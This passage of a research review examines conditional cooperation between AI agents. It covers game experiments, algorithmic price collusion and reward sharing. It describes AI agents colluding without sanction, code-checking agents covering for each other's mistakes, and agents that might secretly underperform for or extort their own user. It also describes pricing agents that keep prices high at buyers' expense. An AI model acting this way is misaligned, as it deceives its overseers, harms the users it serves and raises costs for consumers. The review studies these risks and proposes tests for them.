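### Do simple games tell us much about deployed agents?

All of these results come from games in which the prompt states the moves and the payoffs. A deployed agent has to work out what would count as cooperating. For example, if agent A shares a computing budget with agent B, A has to notice when B's job is urgent and remember when B has done it a favour. Even if A reciprocates perfectly in a game, it might not recognise a favour in a job queue.

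Inaction can also be the problem. In the larger teams that Paliskara and colleagues simulated, most agents never acted, and conditional cooperation doesn't help a group whose members do nothing.

Another problem is that models' training data includes a great deal about the prisoner's dilemma, which Tewolde and colleagues suspect is one reason the models did best in that game. The effects of units and wording also suggest that a score from one prompt may not carry over to another. Affonso planned to test different cover stories and goals but didn't do so at scale.

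A model's behavior in one game doesn't measure its general tendency to cooperate. In matches that Affonso ran, models that cooperated more in the prisoner's dilemma didn't demand less when they bargained over how to divide a sum.

Researchers could instead study properties that an agent would need in many situations, such as whether it notices exploitation that nobody has labelled, distinguishes accidents from deliberate defection, keeps a promise that now works against its interests, and resumes cooperation after a partner makes amends. They could test each property in several tasks, with different wording and units. A property that holds across these changes is more likely to hold in deployment than a score from a single game.

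The two approaches overlap, since the two conditional rates already describe a property of an agent. Measuring a property also requires a task. In a simple game, researchers know exactly how each choice affects the payoffs and which reply is best, whereas in a realistic task they may not be able to tell whether an agent defected or misunderstood.

Failures in simple games are probably more informative than successes. A model that doesn't reciprocate when it can see every move and payoff is unlikely to do so in a busy job queue. A model that does reciprocate could next be tested in a realistic task where its partner defects. For example, agent B could accept several favours in the shared computing queue and then refuse to return one. Researchers could check whether A stops holding back its own jobs, and whether it resumes doing so after B makes up for the refusal.

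## Can conditional cooperation and shared rewards do harm?

Agents that cooperate raise their own payoffs, but they may harm other people. Two shops that both keep their prices high are cooperating, since each gives up the chance to take the other's customers, but those customers pay more. A strategy like tit-for-tat can sustain this arrangement just as it can help two researchers share a computing budget.

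### Pricing algorithms

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, gave each of two simulated firms a learning algorithm and had them set prices repeatedly. The firms sold similar products and couldn't communicate. The algorithm, Q-learning, keeps a table of the long-run profit it expects from each price, given both firms' previous prices. After each period it updates one entry:

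new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit now + δ × best estimate for the next period).

Here α sets the speed of learning, and δ (0.95) plays the role of the continuation probability. The algorithms start by choosing prices at random and gradually shift to the price with the highest estimate.

The firms' profits ended up 70% to 90% of the way from the competitive level, where each firm does the best it can in a single period, to the monopoly level, where the firms maximise their joint profit. In the settings the researchers studied most closely, the figure was 85% with two firms, 64% with three and 56% with four.

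To find out what kept prices high, Calvano and colleagues forced one firm to cut its price for a single period. If both firms had been charging 1.78, for example, the other firm typically responded by cutting its price to about 1.54, and prices usually recovered within 5 to 7 periods. More than 95% of the forced cuts were unprofitable. When the algorithms gave little weight to later profits (δ = 0.35), the gain in profit fell to 16%. The researchers concluded that the algorithms had learned to punish price cuts.

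Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, dispute that conclusion. They trained 1,024 pairs in nearly the same way, then switched learning off and tested the finished agents. Prices were again high, and a forced one-period cut was unprofitable in 92% of pairs. But when they forced a firm to *raise* its price, its rival usually cut its own price then too. A punishment rule may respond to any departure from the agreed prices, so this alone doesn't settle the matter. Two other tests are harder to explain away:

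- They calculated each agent's best possible plan against its partner, instead of a single price cut. The plan would have raised profits by 17.5% on average. In five pairs trained until their behaviour was stable, as in the original study, the figure was 10.4%.
- They paired the agents with a grim trigger player that started by cooperating. Within four periods, 77% of the agents undercut it and set off permanent punishment.

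So the rival's response deters a single price cut but not a well-planned series of them. On this account, prices stay high because the agents stop experimenting before they learn that undercutting is profitable. Customers pay the high prices either way, but the explanation affects which remedies would work. When the researchers paired agents from different training runs, prices fell from 67% to 13% of the way to the monopoly price. A regulator could therefore disrupt this kind of collusion by changing which agents compete with each other, though agents that keep learning can rebuild it over tens of thousands of periods.

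More capable algorithms may learn real punishments. Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, used a newer neural-network method that could reach high prices within 50,000 periods instead of about a million. That is still about six years if each period lasts an hour. In 36% of simulations, the algorithms learned punishments that made it unprofitable to deviate for one period. Frick also cites a study of German petrol stations, where margins rose by almost a third when nearby competitors adopted pricing algorithms but didn't change significantly when only one station did.

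Language models may need much less practice. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) report that pricing agents built on language models quickly reached prices above the competitive level on their own. Seemingly harmless phrases in the prompt affected how high prices rose, and concern about price wars contributed to the high prices. An agent that keeps its price high to avoid a price war is responding to the same kind of threat that makes a selfish agent cooperate with a tit-for-tat player.

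However, high prices don't prove that there is such a threat. *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026) shows that much simpler pricing systems can produce high prices without any punishment. For example, a program that ignores competitors when it estimates demand may underestimate how many customers it would lose by raising its price.

### Q-learning agents compared with people

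The prisoner's dilemma has only two moves, so researchers can read an agent's whole strategy from the table it learns. In *Algorithmic Cooperation*, Kasberger, Martin and colleagues (2026) trained 1,000 pairs of Q-learning agents in each of twelve versions of the game and compared them with people in laboratory experiments. A lone defector earned 50 points, a lone cooperator earned 12, and two defectors earned 25 each. The reward for mutual cooperation, R, was 32, 40 or 48. Each cell gives the agents' cooperation rate, followed by the people's.

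| Continuation probability | R = 32 | R = 40 | R = 48 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0%, 8% | 0%, 21% | 3%, 45% |
| 0.75 | 0%, 19% | under 1%, 60% | 31%, 68% |
| 0.9 | 9%, 36% | 39%, 80% | 66%, 89% |
| 0.95 | 38%, 52% | 55%, 83% | 60%, 88% |

People cooperated more than the agents in all twelve versions, and the difference was statistically significant in eight. The agents often failed to cooperate even where cooperation is possible in theory. With R = 48, grim trigger can support cooperation at a continuation probability as low as 0.08, but the agents cooperated only 3% of the time at 0.5.

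Agents that experimented much more during training cooperated slightly more than people when the continuation probability was 0.95 and R was 40 or 48. When R was 32, the extra experimentation reduced cooperation from 38% to about 8%.

In the four versions most favourable to cooperation, people mainly played tit-for-tat, grim trigger and close variants, while the agents often learned win-stay lose-shift or what Kasberger and colleagues call win-shift lose-shift, which cooperates only after both players have defected. Two agents using win-shift lose-shift alternate between mutual cooperation and mutual defection, averaging 36.5 points each when R = 48. A partner that always defected would average 37.5 and leave the agent with 18.5, so the strategy is easy to exploit. It is also the opposite of reciprocity, because it never cooperates right after its partner has cooperated.

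These agents trained with one fixed partner. When the researchers instead rotated partners within groups of ten, cooperation stayed below 10% except in the two most favourable versions, and grim trigger became the main cooperative strategy.

Selfish learners usually end up defecting, but *Self-Play Q-learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2023) proves that, under certain conditions, two Q-learning agents that start by always defecting can learn the cooperative strategy win-stay lose-shift. The proof applies only to self-play.

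Simple learning agents are therefore not especially prone to cooperate or collude. The methods that Baker, Piche and others developed to make agents reciprocate could change this, because they do not distinguish favours between researchers from favours between sellers.

### What happens when sellers share profits

Sellers that share enough of their profits don't need to punish anyone. The table below shows the price at which neither of two sellers gains by changing its own price in a single period, based on the demand formula from the pricing experiments. The calculation is an illustration and doesn't come from those papers. Each unit costs 1 to supply. The buyers' gain is what the products are worth to them minus what they pay. The last three columns are per 100 potential customers.

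| Share of its profit each seller keeps | Price | Sellers' profit | Buyers' gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.47 | 44.6 | 71.5 | 116.1 |
| 75% | 1.62 | 56.2 | 57.5 | 113.7 |
| 50% | 1.92 | 67.5 | 32.7 | 100.2 |

If each of two sellers gives half of its profit to the other, both do best by charging the monopoly price. Together they gain 22.9, while buyers lose 38.8. If only the sellers are counted, this is a complete success, because each sets its price to maximise their joint profit, and it looks harmful only when the buyers' losses are included.

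A signed agreement to collude would leave evidence, but algorithms can learn to collude without communicating. Calvano and colleagues point out that competition policy typically targets explicit agreements, so this learned collusion would be harder to prosecute.

### Excluding a third party

In Baker's Oasis game, there was only enough food for two of the three agents, and one agent suffered up to 90% of the deaths. Some deaths were unavoidable, but they could have been spread more evenly. Average rewards and survival were still better than among selfish agents, so a designer who checked only those averages would see a clear improvement.

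The training method may have encouraged this. Agents shared rewards only within their own group, so an agent lost nothing by harming an outsider unless the outsider fought back. Baker presents the Oasis results as preliminary and didn't test whether a different way of sharing would have protected the third agent.

A designer who sets up reward sharing within a group has to decide how much outsiders' losses should count. Suppose A can take an action that gives A and B 1 point each but takes 3 points from C. If A gives equal weight to its own points and B's and none to C's, it will go ahead. If A instead gives C's points a weight of w and splits the rest equally between itself and B, the weighted gain is 1 − w and the weighted loss is 3w. A will then refuse only if w is above 1/4.

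Reciprocity can exclude people even when agents don't share rewards. When agents draw on a shared computing budget, an agent whose owner runs one job a month has few favours to trade compared with agents that run many jobs, so it may wait longest even though it has never defected.

### Cooperation nobody asked for

In 2026, OpenAI attributed unsanctioned collaboration between some of its agents to generalisation from multi-agent training.

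Some users of an online forum go further and hypothesize that OpenAI had rewarded agents for their group's total score, which taught them to sacrifice their own scores for the group. This is conjecture, because they don't know how OpenAI calculated the rewards. The arithmetic is at least consistent with it, since a summed reward favours any sacrifice that raises the others' scores by more than it lowers the agent's own. Agents might also keep making such sacrifices after rewards are no longer shared. But they could instead have learned to follow one another's instructions, which wouldn't require a shared reward.

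Cooperation between agents, whatever its cause, is a problem when their owner wants them to work independently. Suppose a company has two agents check each other's code. If each passes the other's mistakes as long as the other does the same, they are conditional cooperators, and the company can't rely on either check.

### Could an agent withhold cooperation from its own user?

An agent that has learned to answer defection with defection might apply that rule to the person it works for. A user might cancel a job the agent had nearly finished, or accidentally give it wrong information. If the agent treated either as defection, it might put less effort into the next task. The user might not notice, and retaliation for a mistake can continue long after it. A more calculating agent could try extortion, helping only as much as it took to get what it wanted from the user.

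Baker acknowledges that letting agents choose when to defect may create many additional safety problems, and that correct choices will be harder to guarantee than with purely cooperative agents. An unconditional cooperator can be exploited, but its user doesn't have to earn its help.

One possible reply is to make cooperation conditional only with other parties' agents. Agent A would cooperate with agent B only while B reciprocated, but would serve its own user however the user behaved. In theory these policies are compatible, because reciprocity protects A's user from exploitation by B, and if A's only goal is to serve its user, it has no interests of its own to protect from the user. A could still refuse a harmful request, but the refusal would depend on the request, not on how the user had treated A.

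In practice, the agent would have to know whom it was dealing with. Agent B might pose as A's user to get unconditional help. Some agents also serve several people whose interests conflict. Baker argues that an agent collaborating with two people who have different goals should expect one of them to be uncooperative at times. That person is both a user and a possible defector, so it is unclear how a rule that separates users from other parties would apply.

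Training might also fail to keep the two kinds of behaviour separate. If OpenAI's explanation is right, its agents carried habits from multi-agent training into situations where nobody wanted them. A habit of retaliating could carry over in a similar way.

Baker's experiments don't test whether reciprocity can be limited to other parties' agents, because his agents had no users. Piche and colleagues trained language models to reciprocate, but tested them only in games against other players. Wang and colleagues paired language models with people, but as opponents in a prisoner's dilemma. A direct test would be to train a model to reciprocate with other parties' agents, then have its own user make mistakes, break promises and cancel work. If the model worked less hard for that user than for a considerate one, and a version without the training didn't, the limit would have failed.
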